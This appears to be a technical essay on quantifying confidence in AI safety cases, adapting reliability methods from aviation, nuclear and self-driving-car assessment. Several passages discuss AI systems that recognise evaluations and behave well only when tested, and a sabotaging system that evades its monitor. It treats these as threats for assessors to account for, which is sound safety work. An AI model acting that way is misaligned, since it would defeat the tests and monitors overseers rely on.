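A leg of a different kind can add more confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood pair the statistical leg with a mathematical proof that the software has no faults, which establishes the claim if the proof's assumptions hold. If there is a 10% chance that those assumptions are false, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. The two legs together give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent, but only 90% if the assumptions always fail together. AI developers have no such proofs for their systems. The nearest equivalent is probably an argument that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm.

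*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a testing leg and a proof leg in more detail. In one example, each leg alone left 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if they were independent, would have given 1.4%. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a newer way to calculate confidence from how a case breaks down its claims.

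### Good results that lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found that favourable evidence can make an assessor less confident. In one example, an assessor starts out 99.6% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, believing that it almost certainly fails about once in 2,500. After the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure, that confidence falls to 66.8%.

This is because the assessor expected about seven failures. If the oracle (the procedure that decides whether each test passed) is working, such a system would show no failures only about 0.2% of the time. The assessor had given a 0.6% chance to the oracle being broken, and seeing no failures raises that to 47%. The assessor thinks a broken oracle usually goes with a faulty specification, and that a system built to a faulty specification would probably be very unreliable.

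In the same model, a successful proof can slightly weaken a strong testing result if errors in the specification and the oracle are closely linked. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that produce these effects. In AI tests, the scorer is the oracle, so a surprisingly clean result is a reason to recheck the scorer's detection rate.

### Finding what two legs share

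Suppose a safety case cites a benchmark and a red-team campaign, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for a clean result. If the two results are independent, the combined ratio is 0.01, and from even prior odds the probability of danger falls to 1%. But if the same automated judge scored both, and there is a 5% chance that it cannot recognise this kind of harm at all, the combined ratio is about 0.053 (assuming that an acceptable system always passes), and the probability of danger is 5%. A third test with the same judge would barely lower that probability, because the combined ratio cannot go below 0.05.

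A shared dataset has a similar effect. If a developer checks two scorers against the same human labels, an error in the labels makes both look better than they are. Shared premises are harder to notice, because a case may state them once or leave them out. For example, if the system behaves differently when it recognizes an evaluation, the benchmark, the red-team campaign and any simulated agent tasks may all fail as evidence at once. Anthropic's argument about hidden misalignment raises the same issue because it depends on a chain of detection claims.

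A reviewer can look for these links by listing each leg's data, scorer and premises side by side. For each item that appears in more than one leg, the reviewer assumes it is wrong and checks which legs still support the claim. If none do, r is at least the chance that the item is wrong, and the developer has to supply either evidence for the item or a leg that doesn't depend on it.

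## Allow for the model being wrong

A developer may still doubt a likelihood model after checking it for independence, representativeness and detection. Engineers who assess software for aircraft and nuclear reactors have faced this problem for more than thirty years. Their methods include the remaining doubt in the calculation. The resulting claims are weaker, but they depend on fewer assumptions.

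### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

The most commonly quoted safety requirement for computers in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once across the fleet, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

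It would take far too long to show by testing that a system meets the requirement. In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

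Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

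These times are so long partly because a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so an hour of flight takes many tests to reproduce. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, testing the same requirement would take about 16 days. Many AI tests have a similar advantage, because a developer can run thousands of prompts in parallel.

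In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but said that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the oracle labels results correctly. They also said that the lowest failure rate anyone can support depends on the system and on what other evidence exists. They rejected a common reading of their 1993 paper, that nobody can ever support a rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000.

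### How conservative Bayesian inference works

Test results alone predict little. Suppose a reviewer starts by thinking every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then sees n independent trials with no failures. The chance that the next n trials also have no failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about 50% when n is large. To justify a higher probability, the reviewer needs some belief from outside the test.

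Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011). It requires only the beliefs that an assessor can defend, and it gives the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would produce.

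Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, work this out for an assessor who holds just one belief, that the system has a probability P of never failing. The remaining probability, 1 − P, belongs to systems that can fail, at rates the assessor knows nothing about. They prove that the worst prior gives all these systems a single failure rate, q. Let y be the chance that a system with that rate passes n trials, so y = (1 − q)^n. After n clean trials:

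chance of a failure in the next n = (1 − P) × y × (1 − y) / [P + (1 − P) × y]

The numerator is the chance that the system can fail, passes the first n trials anyway and then fails at least once in the next n. The denominator is the chance that it passes the first n. The assessor does not know q, so they use the value that makes the result largest. If P is 90%, the result is largest when y is about 0.49, which gives a 2.6% chance of a failure in the next n trials.

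The worst value lies in the middle because a system with a much higher failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower rate would probably pass the next n trials too. For the clean run of 520 prompts, the worst rate is about 0.14%. Since y × (1 − y) is at most a quarter, a quarter of the starting doubt is a good approximation for a confident assessor.

| Starting belief that the system never fails | Worst-case chance of a failure in the next n trials | In the next 10n trials | Over any length of use |
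|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 40% | 50% |
| 70% | 8.9% | 23% | 30% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 0.72% | 1% |

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses this reasoning to justify predictions well beyond the length of a test. An assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, and then sees it run for n hours without a failure, can expect another 10n hours without one. By the formula, the worst-case chance of a failure in those 10n hours is 3.6%.

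### The starting belief does most of the work

The table omits the number of trials because the same figures apply whether the assessor has run ten trials or a million, provided the prediction covers an equal number of future trials. Ten clean trials support a 2.6% figure for the next ten, and a million support the same figure for the next million. More trials let the assessor predict further ahead, but confidence in the prediction depends on the starting belief. A safety case that uses this method therefore has to justify the 90% starting belief at least as carefully as it reports the tests.

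Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of support. The same organisation may have used the same process to build similar products that all turned out to be free of faults. Or the developer may have used checks, such as mathematical proof, that catch a known share of faults, and have estimated how many faults there were to catch. The first kind requires a long record. A developer needs 29 earlier products, all fault-free, to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such products are fault-free.

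Nobody can be certain that even one earlier product was fault-free, since a long history without failures is also consistent with a tiny failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore replace "never fails" with "fails at some very low rate", which barely changes the result if that rate is low enough for the period in question. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes checking the theory by experiment.

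If the system fails once, the belief that it never fails drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo see this fragility as an advantage because it matches what engineers do. If a product with a reputation for perfection fails, they take it out of service and discard the old argument.

They also warn against priors that only look cautious. Suppose the assessor keeps the 90% belief but treats every failure rate as equally likely if the system can fail. This looks pessimistic because it implies that such systems fail 50% of the time on average. But 520 trials without a failure rule out nearly all of those systems, and the chance of a failure in the next 520 falls to about 0.01%, roughly 250 times lower than the worst case. The worst prior also depends on the claim, so an assessor has to work it out again for each one. For example, the prior that gives the highest chance of a failure in the next n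 trials is different from the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a particular failure rate.

### Adding doubt about independence

The calculation so far assumes the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt that assumption too. Their model has two unknown numbers, the system's failure rate and the chance that a failure on one trial is followed by a failure on the next. The trials are independent if the two numbers are equal. If the second is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes. In the extreme case, every trial has the same outcome as the first, so a system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing every trial, however long the test lasts.

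The assessor states a probability, d, that outcomes cluster in this way. The method places d where it does most damage, on a system that is slightly worse than the target and whose trials all have the same outcome. Let c be the starting confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value g, and let b be the target. After n clean trials:

confidence that the rate meets the target = c(1 − g)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c − d)(1 − b)^n + d(1 − b)]

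The first term in the brackets is for good systems, the second for bad systems with independent trials, and the third for bad systems whose trials all match. As n grows, the second term disappears but the third does not change. (The formula applies when c and d add up to no more than 1. Salako and Zhao also allow for negative dependence, where failures tend to alternate with successes, but it makes almost no difference to a clean record.)

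They apply this to the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Such a system can be simple enough to have no faults. Their second paper of 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, gives an example in which the assessor is 70% confident that the system has no faults and wants to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). The table applies the formula to that example with d at 5%, a value from their first paper. The last column replaces "no faults" with a failure rate of one in 100,000.

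| Clean tests | Trials certainly independent, system may be perfect | 5% doubt about independence, system may be perfect | 5% doubt about independence, system cannot be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 83% | 82% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 92% | 89% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 93% | 84% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 93% | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 93% | 0.06% |

Doubt about independence makes little difference at first, but later caps confidence at 93%. If the system cannot be perfect, confidence peaks at about 89% and then falls towards zero. Even a good system with a failure rate of one in 100,000 should have failed about ten times in a million tests, so a record with no failures is better explained by a fault in the testing, such as a generator that produces only easy cases or an oracle that misses failures. Littlewood and Wright found the same effect when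 they modelled a broken oracle.

Very small doubts can matter if the assessor needs high confidence. After 100,000 independent tests without a failure, Salako and Zhao's assessor can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 27,000 if the system may be perfect, or one in 21,000 if it cannot be. If it cannot be perfect, a doubt of only 0.35% about independence raises the limit to at least one in ten. If it may be perfect, a doubt above about 0.7% means the assessor cannot reach 99% confidence in the one-in-10,000 target, however many tests the developer runs.

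The fall towards zero is a worst case, not a forecast. The assessor in the last column could defend only the belief that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, so the method assumes it is exactly one in 100,000. An assessor with reason to expect a lower rate would keep more confidence. After enough clean tests, a developer gains more from checking the test equipment and running positive controls than from running more tests.

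### Why some failures can be reassuring

In their second paper, Salako and Zhao also find that a record with a few failures can eventually support more confidence than a clean one. An early failure followed by a long run of successes rules out the extreme dependence that limited confidence from the clean record, in which every trial has the same outcome as the first. The failure also shows that the oracle can detect at least one kind of failure. As the successes accumulate, a low failure rate becomes the best explanation, and confidence can approach 100%.

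This takes a great many successes, because each failure is also evidence that the system is bad. It also takes enough initial confidence. If the failures are few and isolated, and the assessor believes in clustering at least as strongly as they believe that the system is very reliable, the worst-case confidence stays at zero whatever the later tests find. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to check whether this applies to them before they pay for the testing.

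### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest of these applications to AI, because they depend on machine learning and their developers cannot prove the software correct. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares its method with a well-known RAND Corporation study that used classical statistics to calculate how far cars must drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that rate takes about 300 million miles without a fatal accident.

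Zhao and colleagues add the assessor's partial belief, held before road testing, that the car meets an engineering goal far stricter than the target. They suggest basing this belief on simulation and on a separate safety subsystem, which has a simple job such as stopping the car and so may not need machine learning. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, the formula above (with d at zero) gives 95% confidence in the target after about 75 million clean miles, a quarter of the classical figure.

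A single fatality reverses that advantage. The assessor must now also state the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, which can't be zero because a tyre or an engine can always fail. Zhao and colleagues suggest one in 10^15 miles. In the worst case, a good car has exactly that rate, so a fatality is very strong evidence that the car is bad. With the same starting belief, recovering 95% confidence takes about 1.7 billion miles in all, compared with about 470 million in the classical calculation with one fatality. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the usual methods can be either too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on what the assessor knew beforehand.

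They also address cars that change during the test. A constant failure rate might still be a fair approximation if the safety subsystem stays the same and prevents most accidents while the learning system behind it improves. For a major update or a move to another country, they use two failure rates, one before the change and one after, and ask the assessor for a belief about how the two are related. They warn against basing a safety claim on a fall in how often human drivers have to take over.

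### Add the risk that the argument is flawed

Doubt can extend beyond the statistics to the whole argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a simple formula for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which they applied to claims that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth:

total risk = (chance that the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance that it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

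Suppose the risk estimate in a safety case is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument has a flaw and the risk is really one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10 in a million, so the total is about 11 in a million. Better evidence for the original estimate would hardly help. Even if the developer could reduce the risk under a sound argument to zero, the total would still be 10 in a million.

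*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies the same formula to newly certified aircraft and other critical systems. The safety claim might be wrong because of a false assumption, an overlooked hazard or a simple mistake. If we are 99% confident that the risk per flight is one in a billion, and the risk is one in a thousand if that claim is wrong, then the risk on the next flight is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure.

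Safe operation slowly improves this estimate, because a system with a high accident rate would probably have had an accident by now. With 80% confidence in a claimed accident risk of one in 100,000 per use, the worst-case risk on the next use falls to one in 10,000 only after about 1,000 uses without an accident.

### Backup claims

A developer can reduce the early risk by adding a weaker claim that would hold even if the main one failed. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) notes that safety analyses often already contain material for such claims. This material would be redundant if the main claim were certain, but Strigini thinks regulators are right to like seeing it, because the main claim never is.

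In Strigini's example, a new airliner has a 90% chance of having an accident rate of at most one in 10 million flights and a 10% chance of having a rate of one in 100. The risk of an accident on an early flight is about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the second possibility. The developer might also show that the rate is at most one in 10,000 even if the main claim of one in 10 million is wrong. If that backup claim were certain, the risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

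The backup claim can be wrong too. If there is a 1% chance that both claims are false, the risk is about one in 9,000. This is still a ninefold improvement, from a claim 1,000 times weaker than the main one. Almost all the remaining risk comes from that 1% chance, so the developer should focus further work on finding anything that could make both claims false.

Strigini adds that a backup claim eventually stops helping, because enough operation without an accident rules out the same high accident rates. A backup claim of one in 10,000 makes no further difference after roughly 10,000 uses without an accident. It helps most just after release, when there is the least operating experience. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini likewise find in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (2025) that evidence for even a modest level of safety can improve the estimate of risk in early use.

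### "The chance of a flaw is only a guess"

Leaving the possibility of a flaw out of the calculation amounts to setting its chance to zero, which is almost certainly wrong. The formula is therefore worth using even though nobody knows the chance of a flaw and the result will depend on a guess.

A rough range for the chance of a flaw is often enough for a decision. For the safety case that puts the risk at one in a million, the total risk is about 2 in a million if the chance of a flaw is 0.1%, 11 in a million if it is 1%, and 101 in a million if it is 10%. If the highest tolerable risk is 5 in a million, the chance of a flaw has to be below 0.4%. The reviewer then only has to decide whether anyone could defend a figure that low for an argument of this kind.

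For a single decision about average risk, a reviewer who is unsure about the chance of a flaw can use the average of the plausible values. This avoids the endless series of doubts about doubts that some people worry about. If 0.1% and 10% seem equally likely, the average is about 5%, which gives a total risk of 51 in a million. That average is half the higher figure but about 50 times the lower one, so being unsure about the chance of a flaw is a reason for more caution.

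Data can also improve the guess. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong and by how much. But AI developers have too few past cases to support a low figure. If a developer had published 20 safety cases and none had turned out to be flawed, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a flaw would still be 14%. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 cases without a flaw. Some evidence already counts against a very low figure, since Anthropic's pre-release audits did not indicate misalignment as severe as its incidents later revealed.

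The objection is stronger against the other unknown, the risk if the argument is flawed, because the flaw could be minor or could hide a serious danger. A reasonable starting value is the risk the reviewer would have assigned to the system without the argument. A backup claim can justify a lower one.

### What carries over to AI

The flaw formula and backup claims transfer best to AI safety cases, because neither needs a constant failure rate or independent trials. A developer might argue mainly that its system very rarely attempts sabotage, and add a backup claim that containment and monitoring would stop most attempts. The backup claim has to hold when the main claim is false. A system that sabotages its tasks may also try to avoid the monitor, so a detection rate measured on a cooperative system is poor support for the backup claim.

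Conservative Bayesian inference applies in part to AI safety cases. The version that starts from a belief in perfection does not suit a large language model, because no developer can seriously claim that the model never fails. Salako and Zhao rule it out for self-driving cars for the same reason. That version could still apply to a simple component around the model that engineers can inspect completely, such as a rule that blocks all outgoing network connections.

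The version that starts from a belief in a low failure rate can work for the model itself. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that a system fails on no more than one request in 10,000 and wants to rule out a failure rate above 1%. After 520 independent prompts with no failures, the worst-case chance that the rate is above 1% falls from 20% to 0.14%. If the reviewer has a 5% doubt that the prompts are independent, it falls only to about 6%. Unlike the beta-binomial correction, which handles clustering of a known strength, this method allows for clustering that the tester cannot measure.

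Evaluation awareness has the same effect in this formula as extreme dependence, because a dangerous system that recognises every test passes them all. If a reviewer gives a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, and a 25% chance that a dangerous system would recognise every test, then d is 5%.

The 80% starting belief is harder to justify for AI than for a reactor. A nuclear assessor can cite a simple design and decades of similar products, while an AI developer has a few earlier models that differed in training and abilities. The developer could instead use other evidence about the system, as long as they don't count it again later in the case as a separate argument. If nobody can defend a starting belief, the method still shows how strong it would have to be.

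All these calculations also assume a fixed system, but developers often update their models and safeguards. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model cannot represent updates that remove or add faults. A developer can count one version's clean record towards the next only if it can defend a belief about how the two versions' failure rates compare. Such a belief can go out of date, as happened with UK AISI's judgement about open internet access, which it had formed with earlier models.

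The calculations also assume a known operational profile, but an AI system's profile keeps changing. A fault-free system would stay fault-free whatever its users did, which is one reason Strigini and Povyakalo value claims of perfection. A low failure rate can rise when the profile changes, so the test target has to be stricter by the factor W from the linking assumption.

Developers can learn from safe operation only about failures that someone would notice and that leave time to respond. Releasing a system to a few users first, as operators do with new aircraft, makes sense for harms such as bad medical advice, which would appear early and often enough to measure. It gives much less evidence about a system that behaves well until it has the access or opportunity to do serious damage. Months of safe use at low stakes are like tests that such a system can recognise, so the developer has to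 rely more on backup claims about what the system could do if it tried.

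## Record the assumptions so that a reviewer can test them

A reviewer can check only the assumptions that a developer has written down. A long list is little help, because most of the assumptions on it would not change the decision if they were wrong. The US nuclear industry has a procedure for finding the ones that would, and AI developers could adapt much of it.

### How nuclear assessors treat model uncertainty

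A probabilistic risk assessment is a model of the ways a nuclear plant could have an accident and how often each would happen. The plant's operator may use one to support a request to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example to test a pump less often. The calculated risk has to stay below a numerical limit called an acceptance guideline.

Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, explain how operators and NRC staff should deal with doubt about the result. Engineers usually refer to this document by its number, NUREG-1855. A companion from the industry's research institute, EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), adds detailed methods and a worked example. For doubt about the form of the model, the operator follows four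 steps:

1. List the sources of model uncertainty and the related assumptions. Analysts go through the risk assessment piece by piece, looking for places where experts have not agreed on one approach and the choice affects the result.
2. Drop those that have no bearing on the request and describe the rest. Each description gives the part of the model affected, the assumption, its effect on the calculation and any cautious bias. Bias matters because excessive caution in one part of the model can hide the importance of another.
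3. Run sensitivity cases, which recalculate the risk with a credible alternative in place of the original assumption.
4. Report the results to the decision-maker.

An assumption is key if replacing it with a credible alternative could bring the result up to or past the acceptance guideline, and so influence the decision. The same assumption can be key to one request and irrelevant to another.

The quickest sensitivity case is the most extreme one. Drouin and colleagues describe a plant with an estimated core damage frequency of 3 in 100,000 per year and a limit of 5 in 100,000. If assuming that a component is certain to fail multiplies the frequency by no more than about 1.7, uncertainty about its failure probability cannot by itself push the frequency over the limit, so the analyst can stop there. Otherwise the analyst tries realistic alternatives, or finds the failure probability at which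 the result would cross the limit. Analysts commonly multiply a value by 2, 5 or 10, but they need a reason for the factor they choose.

EPRI's worked example is a hypothetical request to test an emergency cooling pump half as often. The change may add at most one case of core damage per million years of operation. In each sensitivity case, the analyst replaces the best estimate with a value near the top of its plausible range.

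| Assumption changed | Extra core damage per million years | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | No |
| Pump's failure rate between tests | 2.0 | Yes |
| Operators' chance of failing to lower the reactor's pressure | 1.1 | Yes |
| Backup cooling system's chance of failing to start | 0.50 | No |
| Backup system, shared failures of the diesel generators and slow return of outside power, all together | 0.74 | No |

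The pump's failure rate and the operators' error rate are therefore key assumptions. The last row matters because assumptions that are each tolerable alone may exceed the limit together.

The decision-maker sees all of these cases, including the harmless ones. For each case over the limit, the analyst must explain why the original assumption is still the best estimate and, if that explanation is weak, also propose measures to reduce the risk or the doubt. Under NUREG-1855, the operator can narrow the request, improve the analysis, or add safeguards and monitoring. NRC staff independently check the list of key assumptions and may reject an application if the operator has not identified them properly.

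### What AI has instead of consensus models

Nuclear assessors do not have to try alternatives to a consensus model, which Drouin and colleagues define as one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used by an appropriate group of stakeholders. For a regulatory decision, the NRC must also have used or accepted the model for that purpose. One consensus model, the Poisson model, assumes that events that can start an accident happen at random at a constant average rate. An assessor who uses it still has to allow for uncertainty about the rate. If two consensus models for the same question give different results, they no longer count as consensus models, and the assessor has to treat the choice between them as a source of uncertainty.

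Even the nuclear industry has no agreed list of consensus models. EPRI compiled a list of candidates, but the NRC had not reviewed it when the current version of NUREG-1855 came out. Some important questions still have rival models. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) gives the example of MELCOR and MAAP, two computer codes that predict how a reactor core melts. They model debris movement differently, and both perform well against the available data, but few data could show which is right.

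AI safety cases have no consensus models in this sense. The binomial model is widely used, but no body comparable to the NRC has accepted it for prompts that share templates. AI also has no agreed acceptance guideline, so a developer has to set its own limit before anyone can tell which assumptions are key.

The AI field has the beginnings of a standard list of assumptions to check. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list three behind tests of what an existing model can do. Evaluators assume that they have considered every relevant threat, that their test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. Seven more assumptions concern future models, including that warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such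 a list, have outside experts review it, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think many of the assumptions cannot be justified well at present, especially for systems that might cause harm on their own initiative.

A likelihood model can make an assumption on this list testable. A test task is a good stand-in for a dangerous task only if every system that could do the dangerous task would also pass the test. If 20% of dangerous systems could achieve the same result another way and would fail the test, the likelihood ratio of a failed test cannot be lower than 0.2, however well the evaluators ran it.

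EPRI's nuclear procedure requires an analyst to consider only reasonable alternatives, meaning those that have broad acceptance among experts and at least as sound a technical basis as the original assumption. This requirement would work badly for AI, because few likelihood models for AI have broad acceptance, so a developer could use it to dismiss nearly every rival model. Another of EPRI's examples suggests a better rule. If an analyst assumes, with no clear basis, that a component fails half the time in harsh conditions, the analyst should also consider the case where it always fails. The worst-case correlation of 1 for clustered prompts follows the same rule.

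### A register with one row per inference

A developer could record its likelihood models in an assumption register, a table with one row for each inference from a piece of evidence to a claim. A safety case that relies on a benchmark, a red-team campaign and a monitoring record would need at least three rows. Several proposals supply parts of such a table.

Kaur's template for red-team results with no failures is the most detailed, and a developer completes it once for each model and category of harm. Its 22 entries include the trial unit, the exact counts, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between prompts. The developer also reports how often the procedure succeeds against dangerous and acceptable systems, the resulting likelihood ratio and the claim it supports. For harms too rare for any feasible benchmark, Kaur thinks the honest entry is that clean results cannot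 settle the question, with a note of the other evidence the developer relies on. The template covers the likelihood model thoroughly, but its only provision for a rival likelihood model is a second confidence limit that allows for clustering, and it has no entry for what would overturn the claim.

Two more ideas come from Assurance 2.0, a method for building rigorous safety cases. The first is the confirmation measure, a score for how strongly evidence favours a claim over its denial. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, use these measures to decide whether evidence is strong enough to support a claim. A common one, from the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which Kaur also uses. The second is the defeater, a stated reason why a step in the argument might fail. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to look hard for defeaters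 while they build the case and to record how they resolved each one. This guards against looking only for favourable evidence and saves reviewers from repeating the work.

| Field | What the developer writes | Closest existing proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the evidence is supposed to show, with a number | Kaur |
| Data | The counts and where they came from | Kaur |
| Trial | The unit counted as one test, and how the units are grouped | Kaur |
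| Likelihood model | The probability of the data if the system is dangerous and if it is acceptable | Kaur; confirmation measures in Assurance 2.0 |
| Reason | The evidence for using this model | Barnett and Thiergart |
| Strongest rival | The credible alternative that would weaken the claim most | NUREG-1855; defeaters in Assurance 2.0 |
| Result under the rival | The same calculation with the rival model | Sensitivity cases from EPRI |
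| Withdrawal | The observation that would make the developer withdraw the claim | Performance monitoring in NUREG-1855, in part |

The register combines ideas from these works, but none of them proposes it as a whole. The new parts are the single row for each inference, the rival stated as a second likelihood model with its own result, and the withdrawal observation fixed in advance. No developer has used the register yet, so its benefits are untested. The developer should give the version of the system, its tools and safeguards, and the date above the rows, because a change in any of these may invalidate an entry.

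### One row with numbers

Suppose a developer runs the earlier test of 520 prompts, ten from each of 52 templates. An automated judge scores the responses, people check anything it flags, and they find no harmful answers. The developer decided beforehand that a failure rate of 1% would be dangerous and 0.1% acceptable, and that it would release the system only if the chance of danger was at most 10%. Starting from even odds, that requires a likelihood ratio of at most 1/9, or about 0.111.

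| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the system fails on 1% of requests of this kind, rather than 0.1%, is at most 10% |
| Data | 520 responses, no confirmed harmful answers |
| Trial | One response to one prompt, with ten prompts per template |
| Likelihood model | Beta-binomial, with a correlation of 0.1 within templates and a judge that catches 80% of harmful answers. The likelihood ratio is 0.072 and the chance of danger is 6.7% |
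| Reason | An earlier system failed the same test often enough to measure the correlation. The judge caught 40 of 50 known harmful answers |
| Strongest rival | A dangerous system has a 10% chance of recognising every test and behaving well throughout |
| Result under the rival | The likelihood ratio is 0.199 and the chance of danger is 17%, so the claim fails |
| Withdrawal | Four or more harmful answers among 1,000 live requests of this kind, drawn at random and read by people |

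The developer runs sensitivity cases like EPRI's to choose the rival. The 68% in the table is the lower confidence limit on the judge's detection rate.

| Change to the model | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger | Within the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 6.7% | Yes |
| Judge catches 68% of harmful answers | 0.107 | 9.7% | Yes |
| Correlation of 0.15 within templates | 0.101 | 9.2% | Yes |
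| Both of these changes | 0.143 | 13% | No |
| 10% chance that a dangerous system recognises every test | 0.199 | 17% | No |

The claim still holds if either the correlation or the judge's detection rate is varied alone, but it fails if both are varied together, so the developer should treat both as key assumptions. A bigger problem is that the model might recognize the tests. The claim fails if the chance of this exceeds about 3%, and no current measurement could show that the chance is lower. A reviewer who doubts the register's figure of 10% would reach the same conclusion with any figure above 3%.

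Like a nuclear operator, the developer could now narrow the claim, collect better evidence, or add safeguards and monitoring. If it narrows the claim to systems that behave the same whether or not they recognise a test, the case will need separate evidence that this system is one of them.

The withdrawal observation can provide some of that evidence. If live requests are independent and the readers miss no harmful answers, an acceptable system has about a 2% chance of producing four or more harmful answers in 1,000, and a dangerous one has a 99% chance. A count of three or fewer would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.01, making it much stronger evidence than the original test. It would also be less open to the rival explanation, because live requests lack most of the cues that reveal a test.

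Collecting this evidence exposes users to the system before the developer knows whether it is dangerous. If the system is dangerous, about ten of the 1,000 answers will be harmful. For severe harms, the developer would have to use recorded sessions or strong containment instead, and accept a weaker result.

### What the law requires

Of the main legal regimes, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring such a register. A company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty in the assessment, including the possibility that evaluators failed to draw out the model's full ability. The company must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision to proceed and gives the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would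 no longer hold. A withdrawal observation would be a natural way to state those conditions. But the code allows qualitative risk estimates, so a company can comply by giving a verbal grade without a likelihood model.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a developer to publish the assumptions behind a test result or to show how the result would change under different ones. A developer that accurately reports "0 failures in 520 tests" without mentioning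 templates has probably met its duty to report the result.

### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

Some safety engineers distrust numerical confidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Proponents had usually supported these methods with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than an experiment or a study of past cases. When Graydon and Holloway altered the examples, every method could give implausible answers. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

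This is a good reason not to calculate an overall confidence figure from the register. The twelve methods combine judgements about many parts of an argument into one number, which requires rules for how doubts add up. Each row in the register applies Bayes' rule to one set of data under one stated model, then repeats the calculation under another. The register checks each of its numbers with a sensitivity case, which is much like Graydon and Holloway's technique of altering the inputs.

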